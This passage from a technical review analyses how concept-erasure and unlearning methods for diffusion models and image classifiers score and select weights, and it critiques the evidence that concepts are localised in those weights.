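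The ratio is the same whether a weight is changed slightly or removed, because the factor $w_i^2$ in the removal estimate appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The ratio also removes the dependence on the scale of a layer's inputs, but it does not show whether the weight matters at all. A weight with a tiny effect on the forgotten data and an even smaller effect on everything else passes the test easily, and removing it achieves nothing.

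This method comes from classifiers, and its theory fits diffusion models less well because they train on a lower bound of the log-likelihood. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) uses the Fisher information as a Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian, estimating second derivatives from first derivatives. It averages the squared gradients over training images, random noise and time steps. It then uses the result as a regulariser to limit damage to the rest of the model during unlearning, rather than to choose which weights to change. A high Fisher score therefore marks a weight to change if it was computed on the unwanted data, but a weight to protect if it was computed on the rest.

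The Fisher score requires labelled data. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) avoids the need for labels by replacing the squared gradient of the loss with the gradient of the length of the model's output vector. Its results on image classifiers were competitive with those of existing methods. Without labels, the score can only measure how strongly a weight affects the output, whether or not the output is correct.

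### Activations instead of gradients

Some methods avoid the backward pass entirely. Their score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. For the weight that connects input $j$ of a layer to output $i$, it is

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2$$

where $X_j$ collects the values of input $j$ over all tokens in some sample data. Removing the weight changes the output by $W_{ij}X_j$, and $S_{ij}$ is the exact length of that change. No Taylor expansion is necessary, because a linear layer is linear in its weights.

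Sun and colleagues explain the need for the second factor with an example output, $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Suppose $w_1$ is the smaller weight but $x_1$ is much larger than $x_2$. Pruning by weight size would remove $w_1$, although $w_1x_1$ supplies most of the output. In the language model LLaMA-7B, removing half the weights by size alone cut average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 46.9%, while removing half by Wanda score cut it to 54.2%. This shows that the score is good at identifying weights a model can lose. Concept removal uses the other end of the ranking to find weights whose loss does specific damage, and the LLaMA results don't test that.

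This score is simple, but it measures a weight's effect only on the output of its own layer. Optimal Brain Surgeon, a second-order pruning method, reduces to this score if one ignores interactions between weights and replaces the model's overall objective with the output of a single layer. Later layers might cancel a large change in that output, while a small change might determine what the image shows. Gradients account for these later effects, at least to first order.

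In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) apply the score to the second matrix of each feed-forward layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They run pairs of prompts, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", from the same starting noise and compute each weight's score for the style prompts and for the plain ones. Here too, "neuron" means a single weight. A weight is a "skilled neuron" at a given denoising step if its score with the style prompts is among the highest in its row and exceeds its score with the plain prompts.

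The comparison between the prompts depends only on the hidden unit $j$. $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both scores, so the style score is higher whenever $\|X_j\|_2$ is higher for the style prompt. All weights that leave a unit therefore pass or fail together, and a unit passes whether it responds 1% or ten times more strongly to Van Gogh prompts. The magnitude of an individual weight affects only its rank in the row. In effect, the method finds units and then takes their largest outgoing weights.

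*Forget-It-All* by Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) adds a third factor, the absolute cosine between the input and the output $Y_i$ of the layer. They intend it to lower the score of a weight whose signal is unrelated to the output it feeds. They present their score as an alternative to multiplying weights by gradients, but apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the two are the same calculation with a different objective:

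$$|W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2\,|\cos(X_j,Y_i)|=\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\|Y_i\|_2}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

The right-hand side is the absolute value of weight times gradient when $J$ is the length of one output channel. This derivative can be computed from a forward pass alone. Without the outer absolute value, the scores of all weights feeding a channel would sum to the length of its output, with positive scores adding to that length and negative scores subtracting from it. Taking the absolute value gives a weight that reduces the length the same score as one that increases it by the same amount.

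Deng and colleagues also compare prompts more strictly. If $\mu_c$ is a weight's average score with the concept in the prompt, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the average and standard deviation without it, the final score is

$$\max(0,\ \mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b)$$

A slight rise is no longer enough, and the size of the gap counts.

Both methods use less memory than computing gradients does, but they aren't necessarily faster. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing an object took 230 seconds and 4.0 GB with ConceptPrune, compared with 66 seconds and 8.2 GB with CAD. ConceptPrune is slower because it has to generate several images to collect activations.

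### Weights that work against a concept

Cones shows most clearly why the sign matters. Liu and colleagues searched for weights where shrinking lowers $L_{\text{con}}$, their loss for implanting a new subject. They did not consider enlarging weights, because that has no natural limit. If a weight shrinks from $w$ to $\alpha w$, the first-order change in the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}}(\alpha w)-L_{\text{con}}(w)\approx-(1-\alpha)\,w\frac{\partial L_{\text{con}}}{\partial w}$$

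so the loss falls when $w\,\partial L_{\text{con}}/\partial w>0$. That is their criterion for a concept neuron. Their theorem adds that the fall is proportional to the square of this product. This holds only because, in their derivation, each weight shrinks by an amount proportional to its own score. If all weights shrink by the same percentage, the fall is proportional to the product itself.

In practice, Liu and colleagues multiply every weight by a gate $\xi$ that starts at 1, train the gates by gradient descent rather than relying on a single gradient, and zero the weights whose gates have fallen below a threshold. At the start, the derivative of the loss with respect to a gate is $w\,\partial L_{\text{con}}/\partial w$, so the first step follows the criterion. Later steps also respond to curvature and to changes in the other gates. But any gate below the threshold is set to 0, even if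 it has fallen only part of the way. If B's numbers described this loss, B's gate would settle at 0.5, and setting it to 0 would cancel the improvement.

Zeroing the weights still works. Immediately afterwards, the attention map for the made-up name V* shows the subject's outline, and the subject then appears in the picture. A single subject requires zeroing about 1.3% of the weights in the attention layers. Liu and colleagues also trained the selected weights at several numerical precisions, and the sample pictures looked about as good as with zeroing. The exact values of these weights apparently matter little once they stop interfering.

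Masks for different subjects can be combined. When Liu and colleagues zeroed the weights for a particular cat together with those for a wooden pot, the model could draw both in one scene. The two masks shared 2.42% of their weights in one self-attention layer, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the subjects are well separated. The overlap is small but probably greater than chance, since two random masks that each cover 1.3% of a layer would share only about 0.7%. A mask computed for both subjects at once shared 53% of its weights with the combined mask, so more than one set of weights works.

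Liu and colleagues compared Cones with three other customisation methods, using 20 prompts and 50 images per prompt. For one subject, the images from Cones matched the prompts best (0.361, against 0.352 for the next method) but resembled the subject slightly less than those from two of the other methods. For four subjects, after a further search within the combined mask, Cones scored highest on both measures.

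To compare this with CAD, set $J=-L$. The Cones criterion then becomes $w\,\partial J/\partial w<0$, so its "concept neurons" have the same sign as C, and CAD would call them negative components. CAD-Amplify, the version of CAD that strengthens a concept, zeroes the weights with the lowest scores. Nguyen and colleagues tried it on five objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how often a classifier recognised them:

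| Object | Before | After | Other objects before | Other objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2% | 27.6% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 98.2% | 79.2% | 76.3% |
| Church | 76.2% | 93.8% | 78.4% | 74.4% |
| Gas pump | 79.0% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Tench | 80.4% | 93.4% | 77.9% | 77.6% |

These are large gains for an edit that only deletes weights. The measurement probably overstates them somewhat, because the scores come from five photographs per object that the same classifier had already recognised. Part of the gain may come from the model drawing objects in a way that this classifier recognises more easily. Results elsewhere were less consistent. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the rate for parachutes rose from 63.2% to 96.4%, but the rate for cassette players rose only from 15.6% to 18.6%. Nudity detections rose from 798 to 991 in version 1.4 and from 761 to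 786 in version 2.1.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret the negative components as weights that suppress a concept. Negative scores alone would be weak evidence for this. Training fits the weights to millions of pictures at once, so for any five pictures, many weights will be slightly too large or too small, and shrinking some of those will reduce the error. The interpretation is supported by the fact that zeroing the most negative weights makes the object appear much more often and does little harm to the other objects. Even so, these weights may normally help produce other concepts that compete with this one, so suppressing it may not be their function.

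Taking absolute values is risky when the edit removes a concept by setting weights to zero. The absolute value of $w\cdot g$ ranks C above both A and B, even though zeroing C strengthens the concept. ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All run this risk because their scores have no sign. Comparing prompts doesn't remove the risk, since a weight that opposes Van Gogh's style may also be most active when the prompt asks for Van Gogh. SalUn also uses absolute values, but they do less harm there because retraining computes a new gradient at each step, which determines the direction each weight moves.

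## Turning scores into a selection of weights

An influence score ranks the weights but doesn't determine how many to select. To get a mask, researchers have to choose a cut-off, decide which weights to rank against each other, and merge the rankings from different denoising steps or concepts. These choices determine which weights count as "concept neurons" and how many there are.

### Cut-offs

Fan and colleagues let a weight change if its absolute gradient reaches a threshold $\gamma$:

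$$m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\partial L/\partial w_i|\ge\gamma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They set $\gamma$ to the median, which makes half of the weights editable, or about 430 million of the roughly 860 million in Stable Diffusion's U-Net. They call it the median of the gradient vector, but they must mean the median of the absolute values, because the median of the signed gradients would be close to zero and make nearly every weight editable.

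Fan and colleagues also tried a soft threshold in place of this hard, yes-or-no one, but it did worse. When an image classifier had to forget a random 10% of its training pictures, its average difference from a retrained model across four measures was 1.15 percentage points with the hard threshold and 2.19 with the soft one. When it had to forget half of the pictures, the differences were 2.65 and 4.30.

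CAD's masks are far smaller. Nguyen and colleagues sort the weights by signed score and zero the $k$ highest, about 0.1% of the weights for an object. The type of edit explains much of the difference, because zeroing half of a model's weights would destroy it, whereas retraining can leave a selected weight almost unchanged.

In both methods the researchers choose the size of the mask, so it doesn't measure how many weights a concept uses. A made-up word would get as large a mask as "golf ball". TRuST's threshold depends on the scores instead:

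$$\gamma=\mu+\xi\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the absolute gradients and $\xi$ is a number that the user picks. If a few gradients stand far above the rest, only those few pass. But almost any large set of gradients contains some that lie two standard deviations above the mean, so the made-up word would probably get a mask here too. Finding a small mask is therefore no evidence for the localisation hypothesis until someone has tested what the mask does.

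The selection also depends on which weights are ranked against each other. ConceptPrune ranks the weights in each row of a matrix separately, as the pruning method Wanda does. A row holds all the weights that feed one output, so no output can lose more than a set share of its inputs at any one step. But this method picks candidates from every row, including rows that have nothing to do with the concept.

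Forget-It-All selects a weight only if its score is in the top share $r_2$ of both its row and its layer. Suppose a layer has two rows of ten weights, $r_2$ is 10%, and the two highest scores are both in the first row. The row rule picks the highest-scoring weight in each row and the layer rule picks the two in the first row, so only the first row's highest-scoring weight satisfies both. Requiring both limits how many weights a row can lose, but some rows may lose none. The selection is therefore not always evenly distributed across outputs, contrary to what Deng and colleagues write.

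### What TRuST counts as a neuron

Mansi and colleagues tested three values of $\xi$ with the CIP loss. They reported combined accuracy, which is the average of the removal rate for the target and the retention rate for everything else.

| $\xi$ | Steps needed | Combined accuracy | Size of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 93.37% | 34 neurons |
| 2 | 110 | 100% | 15 neurons |
| 3 | 300 | 100% | 7 neurons |

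The largest selection needed the fewest steps but was less accurate, and the average accuracy doesn't show whether removal or retention suffered. With seven neurons, the model still reached 100% but took almost three times as many steps as with fifteen. Mansi and colleagues chose $\xi=2$ as a compromise.

The table's counts of 34, 15 and 7 are surprisingly small for a method that defines a concept neuron as a single weight. The query, key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 contain about 32 million weights. If their gradients were normally distributed, about 16%, 4.5% and 0.9% of the absolute values would exceed the three thresholds, or roughly 5 million, 1.4 million and 290,000 weights. Real gradients have more extreme outliers than a normal distribution, which would reduce the counts, but a reduction by a factor of 40,000 or more is hard to believe.

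The attention head is a more plausible unit. Each cross-attention layer divides its queries, keys and values among eight heads, so the 16 layers contain 384 slices of query, key or value matrix, each belonging to one head. Selecting 34, 15 or 7 of these slices would mean selecting 9%, 4% or 2%, which are ordinary shares for thresholds of this kind. Mansi and colleagues also plot gradients averaged per head, and they describe switching off concept neurons by zeroing their activations, which individual weights don't have. This reading is an inference from the numbers, but the formal definition and the pseudocode both work weight by weight.

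The difference matters for the localisation hypothesis. It would be remarkable if fifteen single weights controlled a concept, but much less surprising if fifteen slices did, since those would contain between about 200,000 and 3 million weights, depending on their layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, use "neuron" even more broadly. Their "Unit Neuron" is a whole linear module, which may hold more than a million weights. They choose modules by comparing their responses to a prompt for the concept with their responses to an empty prompt. Neuron counts from two papers are therefore comparable only if both state the unit.

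### Comparing the concept with other prompts

A weight may score high because it matters for every picture. ConceptPrune therefore selects only weights that score higher, by any margin, with the concept in the prompt than without it. Chavhan and colleagues apply this condition to the top 2% of weights in each row for styles and objects, 1% for nudity and 5% for changing the gender of people in pictures.

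Forget-It-All demands a larger gap. Its score, $\max(0,\mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b)$, is a weight's average with the concept minus the average and the standard deviation without it. Three invented weights illustrate the difference:

| Weight | $\mu_c$ | $\mu_b$ | $\sigma_b$ | Higher with the concept? | Forget-It-All score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.4 | yes | 0 |
| E | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | yes | 0.6 |
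| F | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | yes | 0 |

All three pass ConceptPrune's comparison. Forget-It-All drops D because its rise is smaller than the usual variation between pictures. It also drops F, which rises as much as E but varies more without the concept.

Deng and colleagues describe a positive score as a statistically significant increase. Whether the increase is significant depends on the number of images, which they give as 50 in their description of the method and 10 in their experiments. If a weight's scores are normally distributed and unaffected by the concept, chance would give it a positive score at a given step about four times in a million with 50 images for each kind of prompt, and about 2.6% of the time with 10. The later ranking should remove most of these false candidates because their scores are small, but using 10 images makes the selection much noisier than using 50.

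More images wouldn't fix a poorly chosen comparison prompt. Forget-It-All compares "a golf ball on the table" with "a table", and ConceptPrune compares a parachute in a garden with a garden. Each comparison prompt leaves out the object entirely, so weights that help draw any small thing in the foreground can be selected, as can weights for balls in general. A comparison with "a tennis ball on the table" would isolate the golf ball better. This lack of specificity shows in ConceptPrune's results, where removing the English springer, a breed of dog, also removed some related breeds.

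Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, compare gradients instead of activations, and they score whole layers or attention heads. For module $l$ with weights $\theta_l$, let $g_l^f$ be the gradient of a loss on the data to forget and $g_l^r$ the gradient of a loss on the data to retain. The score is

$$\phi(l)=\frac{\|g_l^f\|_2}{\|\theta_l\|_2+\varepsilon}\,\big(1-\cos(g_l^f,g_l^r)\big)^{\alpha}$$

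where $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the retained data count. RAZOR unlearns by raising the forget loss, so each module moves in the direction of $g_l^f$. If $g_l^r$ points the same way, the step also raises the loss on retained data. The cosine is then 1 and the score is 0. At right angles the second factor is 1, and for opposite gradients it is $2^\alpha$, because a step that forgets the target then also improves the retained data. With $\alpha=1$, a module whose first factor is 2 and whose cosine is 0.9 scores 0.2. It loses to a module with a first factor of only 0.5 and a cosine of 0, which scores 0.5.

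Comparing directions is an advantage over methods that measure only the size of a response. The first factor is less convincing, because it depends even more on the scale of a layer's inputs than gradient size does. Doubling the weights and halving the inputs leaves the pictures unchanged but cuts the score to a quarter. In Stable Diffusion, Ranjan and colleagues search only the text encoder, so their selection doesn't show which parts of the U-Net generate the concept.

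### Combining masks over denoising steps

ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All score every weight at every denoising step, but a weight set to zero stays zero at all of them. ConceptPrune zeroes every weight selected at any of the early steps, usually about the first ten of 50. It reports that this is enough for most concepts, though it used 20 steps for changing gender, and suggests that the model settles styles and objects early and adds fine detail later.

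They report that skilled neurons make up 1% to 3% of the matrices they search, but they define this share on the mask for a single step. The mask they apply is the union of the masks from different steps, so it is at least as large as any one of them. How much larger depends on how much the masks overlap.

With a union, one brief spike is enough for a weight to be selected. Deng and colleagues want weights that respond persistently, so they average over all $T$ steps. If $S_t$ is a weight's contrastive score at step $t$, its combined score is

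$$A=\frac12\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t+\frac12\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[S_t>\tau_t]$$

The first half is the average strength of the response. The second half is the share of steps at which the weight is among the strongest in its layer, with $\tau_t$ as the cut-off.

The two halves have different units, so weighting them equally is arbitrary. Suppose weight G has a score of 20 at two of 50 steps and 0 otherwise, and weight H has a score of 0.3 at 40 steps and 0 otherwise. If all the nonzero scores are above the cut-off, G gets $\frac12(0.8+0.04)=0.42$ and H gets $\frac12(0.24+0.8)=0.52$, so the persistent weight ranks higher. If every score in the layer is multiplied by ten and the frequencies stay the same, G gets 4.02 and H gets 1.6, which reverses the ranking. Whether Forget-It-All ranks persistent weights above those with brief spikes therefore depends on the scale of the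 activations, which can differ between layers.

Combining denoising steps isn't necessary if the edit can change from one step to the next. According to Li and colleagues, NeurErase switches off its selected neurons only during the early steps. This requires intervening every time the model runs, whereas a model with zeroed weights can be saved and distributed like any other.

### Combining masks over several concepts

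To remove several objects at once, Chavhan and colleagues again take a union, this time of the masks for all the objects. They warn that removing a very large number of objects may reduce image quality. Some of the accumulated weights are also likely to be useful for most pictures.

Forget-It-All tries to identify these shared weights by counting how many of the $C$ masks contain each weight, where $C$ is the number of concepts to remove. It protects a weight if the count reaches $\lceil\alpha C\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is a share chosen by the user. With ten concepts and $\alpha=0.5$, it zeroes a weight that appears in one to four masks and protects one that appears in five or more. Deng and colleagues call the protected weights concept-agnostic neurons. They report that a plain union of the masks severely degraded the images, and that a small subset of weights responded to most or all of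 the concepts.

The rule works only for several concepts. For a single concept, the threshold is 1 for any $\alpha$, so the method would protect every weight it selected. The same happens with two concepts and $\alpha=0.5$.

The rule also counts masks only for the concepts to be removed. A weight that is used for one of them and for a hundred retained concepts appears in only one mask, so the method zeroes it. The rule can also keep weights that should be removed when the targets resemble each other. If the task is to remove ten breeds of dog, the weights that all ten masks share may well be the ones that draw dogs, and the rule keeps them. The ten objects in Deng and colleagues' main test, which include a church, a golf ball and a French horn, are mostly too different to reveal this problem. Counting masks over a separate set of retained concepts would identify the weights to keep more directly.

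### Fixed and recomputed masks

SalUn computes its mask once, from the original model. TRuST computes a new mask after every update, and Mansi and colleagues report that the selected set changes each time. If the first edit doesn't remove enough, RAZOR recomputes all the scores, adds the highest-scoring new layer and edits again, for up to six rounds. Its selection can only grow, whereas TRuST can also deselect weights.

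Some change in the gradients is unavoidable because they depend on the current weights. After an update $\Delta$, the new gradient is approximately $g+H\Delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A weight's gradient shifts whenever its entry in $H\Delta$ isn't zero, even if the edit didn't change that weight.

Mansi and colleagues illustrate the change by plotting the number of concept neurons in SalUn after each step. SalUn's usual cut-off is the median, which always selects half of the weights when recomputed, so this number couldn't change. The plot must therefore use another rule or keep the original threshold. With a fixed threshold, the count would fall if all gradients shrank together, even if their ranking stayed the same. The count also doesn't show how much two successive masks overlap.

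Mansi and colleagues interpret the change as a shift in how the model represents the concept, which makes an old mask outdated. However, the concept can't move into new weights, because TRuST updates only the weights in the current mask, and a weight that enters the mask for the first time still has its original value. But that weight's role can change. In an earlier example, two weights backed each other up, with $J=1-(1-w_1)(1-w_2)$ and both equal to 1. The gradient for $w_2$ is $1-w_1$, so it rises from 0 to 0.5 as $w_1$ falls from 1 to 0.5. A recomputed mask can then include $w_2$, which a fixed mask would have missed.

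The mask can also change without any shift in the concept. Let $J=2w_1^2+\frac12w_2^2$, with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$. Each weight contributes 2 to $J$, but their gradients are 4 and 2, so a mask with room for one weight selects $w_1$. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 reduces $w_1$ to 0.2 and its gradient to 0.8. The next mask selects $w_2$, although its value, gradient and contribution have not changed. The score changes as optimisation proceeds and is highest for whichever weight currently has the largest gradient. Reselecting the steepest coordinates at every step is a standard optimisation technique called greedy coordinate descent, and it can work well on functions that store no concept. SalUn++ needing fewer steps than SalUn is therefore compatible with either explanation.

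Random variation probably also contributes. TRuST may compute a mask from as few as five examples, and new images or noise would push some weights across the threshold even if the model hadn't changed.

Recomputing the mask also makes the number of selected neurons a poor measure of the edit's size. If the counts in the test of $\xi$ stayed constant during training, the setting that selected seven neurons at each of 300 steps made 2,100 selections in total, compared with 1,650 for $\xi=2$ and 2,380 for $\xi=1$. Many of these must be repeats if the neurons are actually slices, since there are only 384 slices. Either way, the three settings may have changed similar numbers of distinct neurons in total, although their masks differed in size by a factor of almost five. Mansi and colleagues conclude that the information about a concept is spread across the network.

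Two checks could separate these explanations. Computing the mask twice without an update in between would show how much of the change is random. The second check is to zero the weights selected later in the original model, both alone and together with the weights selected first. This would show whether the later weights carried part of the concept from the start or became important only after the edit.

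## Testing whether the selected weights carry the concept

Researchers who say a concept is "localised" in certain weights may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the others.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Prediction: the scores show what an edit will do | Edit many sets of weights and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones |
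| Necessity: the model cannot draw the concept without these weights | Zero them and count how often the concept still appears |
| Specificity: the weights matter for this concept and much less for others | Zero them and count the other concepts, or compare the masks for different concepts |
| Benefit: editing these weights works better than editing others | Apply the same edit to a random mask of the same size |

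A mask that covers the whole model passes the necessity test, because a model with every weight set to zero can't draw parachutes, but the mask isn't specific to parachutes. A weight can also be specific to parachutes but unnecessary, because another weight does the same job. If retraining almost any part of the network can suppress a concept, weights that pass the first three tests may be no better to edit than randomly chosen ones.

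### Predicting the effect of an edit

CAD predicts how much its objective $J$ will fall by summing $w\cdot g$ over the weights it removes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this 1,000 times by zeroing a small random portion of the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and comparing the predicted change in $J$ with the actual one. They report a good correlation and conclude that the scores are reliable enough to analyse what each weight contributes to a concept.

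Random sets are an easy test, though, because the estimate is worse for the weights that CAD zeroes to erase an object, which are the 0.1% with the highest scores. These weights tend to be large, which makes the neglected second-order term large too. Selecting the highest scores also favours weights whose scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 weights all have a true effect of 1, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ten weights picked at random will have an average estimate of about 1, while the ten with the highest estimates will average about 2.3.

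Removing random sets of weights also provides very little information about how the selected weights interact. If each set contained 0.1% of the weights, the chance that a given set included both members of any particular pair of CAD-selected weights would be one in a million. Over 1,000 sets, only about one in a thousand of these pairs would have been removed together, whereas the edit removes all the selected weights at once.

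A high correlation doesn't show that the predictions are the right size. If every actual change were half the predicted one, the correlation would still be perfect. A better test would be to zero the top 100 weights, then the top 1,000, then the top 10,000 and so on, and plot the predicted fall in $J$ against the actual fall. This would still only test predictions about $J$, which measures how much the prompt changes the predicted noise, not whether a parachute appears in the picture.

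The error in the linear estimate depends on how far the edit moves the model as well as on how many weights it changes. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the localisation hypothesis makes the estimate more accurate, since only a few weights have to change. But an edit that makes a common object almost disappear is a large change, even if it involves few weights.

### Removing the selected weights

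Mansi and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs the concept neurons that TRuST had identified to draw each concept, by switching them off without retraining. With 23 neurons off, Van Gogh's style disappeared from the sample pictures, but some unrelated pictures also got worse. With all 14 neurons for "Dog" off, the model still drew dogs. They conclude that information about a dog is spread across the whole network, and they use this to justify selecting new neurons at every training step.

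The Van Gogh result is limited evidence that the selected neurons carry the style. A painter's style depends on fine texture, which almost any damage to the model might disrupt while leaving a dog recognisable. Switching off 23 random neurons of the same kind would show whether the selection mattered, but the main paper on TRuST doesn't include this control. It also shows only sample pictures for both concepts and gives no counts of how often the style or the dog appeared.

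The model may have kept generating dogs because other weights also carry the concept, as Mansi and colleagues believe. But the score may also have picked the wrong neurons, or the threshold may have been so strict that it left out most of the right ones. One could test this by switching off neurons one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, until the dogs disappear, then repeating the process in random order. The first run should need far fewer neurons if the scores are informative, and about as many as the second if the concept is spread evenly across neurons.

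Even a clear failure of this kind would not show that the selected weights are unrelated to dogs. If either of two weights can produce the concept without the other, neither is necessary, although both carry it. Necessity is therefore a property of a whole set of weights, and a moderately large set can be necessary even when no small set is.

CAD provides better evidence that the selected weights are necessary, because Nguyen and colleagues counted the results. In the experiment with enlarged negative weights, they also tested zeroing each object's positive weights instead. Averaged over the ten objects, the image classifier recognised the requested object in 78.2% of the original model's pictures and 1.6% of the edited model's. With ordinary prompts, then, the model rarely drew these objects without the selected weights.

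This still does not show that the weights stored the objects. Doubling the negative weights while leaving the positive ones in place reduced recognition to 3.5%, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge may still exist in the positive components. An object can therefore disappear from the picture because the edit suppresses it, even if the model still stores it. Zeroing a weight could have the same effect if the weight only passes on information that earlier layers produced.

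### Specificity to one concept

The same experiment is good evidence of specificity. Recognition of the target fell to 1.6%, while average recognition of the other nine objects fell only from 78.2% to 70.4%. General damage can't explain this difference, because a mask for churches that simply made the model worse would harm parachutes about as much as churches. Each of the ten masks mainly affected its own object, so the scores must contain information about the particular concept. This conclusion holds even without a random-mask control, because each edit can be compared across the nine other objects.

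The test would be harder with related objects. A mask that removes the tench, a fish, might also remove most other fish, and testing on the nine comparison objects would not reveal this. More than one set of weights also passes the test. Doubling the weights with negative scores reduced recognition of the other objects to 70.6%, almost the same as zeroing those with positive scores. If both sets came from the same objective, they have no weights in common, since no weight has both a positive and a negative score. So even when a mask is highly specific, it may be possible to remove the concept by changing other weights.

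Another way to study specificity is to compare the masks themselves. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, did this for image classifiers. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained on either CIFAR-10 or its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. For ten classes in each dataset, they computed SalUn's mask at its default size of half the weights. They then measured the overlap between masks with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. If two unrelated masks each contain a share $r$ of the weights, the expected overlap is

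$$J_0=\frac{r^2}{2r-r^2}=\frac{r}{2-r}$$

which is 1/3 when $r$ is one half.

| Compared with the mask for one class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask for another class | 0.397 | 0.405 |
| Mask for all retained classes together | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| Mask from the same pictures with random labels | 0.674 | 0.727 |
| Fisher mask for the same class | 0.832 | 0.937 |

The Fisher mask selects the half of the weights with the highest average squared gradient. Habbati and colleagues summarise the first row in a "specificity index", the excess overlap as a share of the largest possible excess:

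$$\frac{J_{\text{other}}-J_0}{1-J_0}$$

It is 0.096 for CIFAR-10 and 0.107 for CIFAR-100, and ranges from 0.09 to 0.11 across repeated runs. They conclude that the masks are barely specific to a class, since SalUn selects largely the same weights whichever class it has to forget.

These numbers come closer to supporting the opposite conclusion, that different classes get largely different masks. A Jaccard index of 0.397 means that masks for two different classes share about 57% of their weights, when chance alone would give 50%. If the selection ignored the class, the masks would be nearly identical and the index would be close to 1. The other rows support this reading. Two masks made from the same pictures share about 81% of their weights on CIFAR-10 even when one uses random labels, and about 91% when they differ only in the kind of score.

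The selection thus depends heavily on which pictures go into it, but those differences may not reflect anything useful about the class. A trained classifier makes few mistakes on its training pictures, so a handful of difficult ones may dominate the gradient. One could check this by splitting a class's pictures in half and computing a mask from each half. If the two masks agreed much better than masks for different classes do, the scores would reflect something about the class as a whole, but if they agreed no better, most of the selection would be noise.

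### Selected weights against random ones

A mask can differ from class to class without making unlearning any better. Habbati and colleagues also tested whether SalUn's mask improves unlearning, in what they describe as the first controlled test of the mask. They started each run from the same trained classifier and trained it to give the wrong label for pictures of one class and the right label for everything else. They did this with SalUn's mask, with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, keeping the learning rate, data and number of epochs the same. They repeated the comparison for ten classes in each dataset, with three random seeds per class.

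Judged by their output, all three versions worked, since the classifiers never gave the forgotten class as their answer. Habbati and colleagues therefore looked at the internal features, the values the network computes just before its final layer. Their main measure, prototype recovery, averages the features of five pictures of the forgotten class and gives the percentage of other pictures of that class that can be recognised by their closeness to this average. A high percentage means the class is still easy to find inside the model.

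| Model | Recovery, CIFAR-10 | Recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| Unlearned with SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Unlearned with a random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Unlearned without a mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Unlearned with a Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

Habbati and colleagues used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference between two methods doesn't prove that they are equal. On CIFAR-10, the test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction for every comparison between SalUn's mask, the random mask and no mask. On CIFAR-100, the same comparisons were inconclusive, because results varied so much between classes that the test would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten.

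They also trained a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, to find the forgotten class in the features. Its results under the three conditions were statistically equivalent, differing by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

This is the most direct evidence against a benefit from SalUn's selection, but on CIFAR-10 a good mask had little room to stand out. Unlearning lowered recovery there by only about one point whichever mask was used, while retraining lowered it by more than 50. The masks performed equally well because none of them removed much from the features. On CIFAR-100, unlearning lowered recovery by about 40 points, so a difference would have been easier to see, but the comparison was inconclusive. The gap between SalUn's mask and the random one was 1.2 points, which is small relative to that drop.

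The linear probe also left little room for the masks to differ. It detected the forgotten class 98.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 after unlearning with SalUn's mask, but 91.8% of the time even in a model retrained without that class. The statistical test's five-point margin is nearly as wide as this 6.2-point gap, so the test is less demanding than it sounds. The masks probably do perform alike, though, because the measured differences were far smaller than the margin.

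SalUn's mask covers half of the weights, so a random mask of the same size will contain about half of the weights in SalUn's mask, which could hide a benefit of SalUn's selection. Habbati and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on three classes with masks covering 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the weights. The results on CIFAR-10 stayed close at every size, and neither mask had a consistent advantage. They also report that SalUn's mask overlaps with random masks exactly as much as chance predicts, but this would be true of any fixed mask, so it isn't evidence about SalUn.

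### Why the masks performed alike

Habbati and colleagues explain the result by arguing that every mask changes much the same part of the network, because the gradient is concentrated in the later layers. Before any masking, the last two groups of layers and the final classification layer account for about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100.

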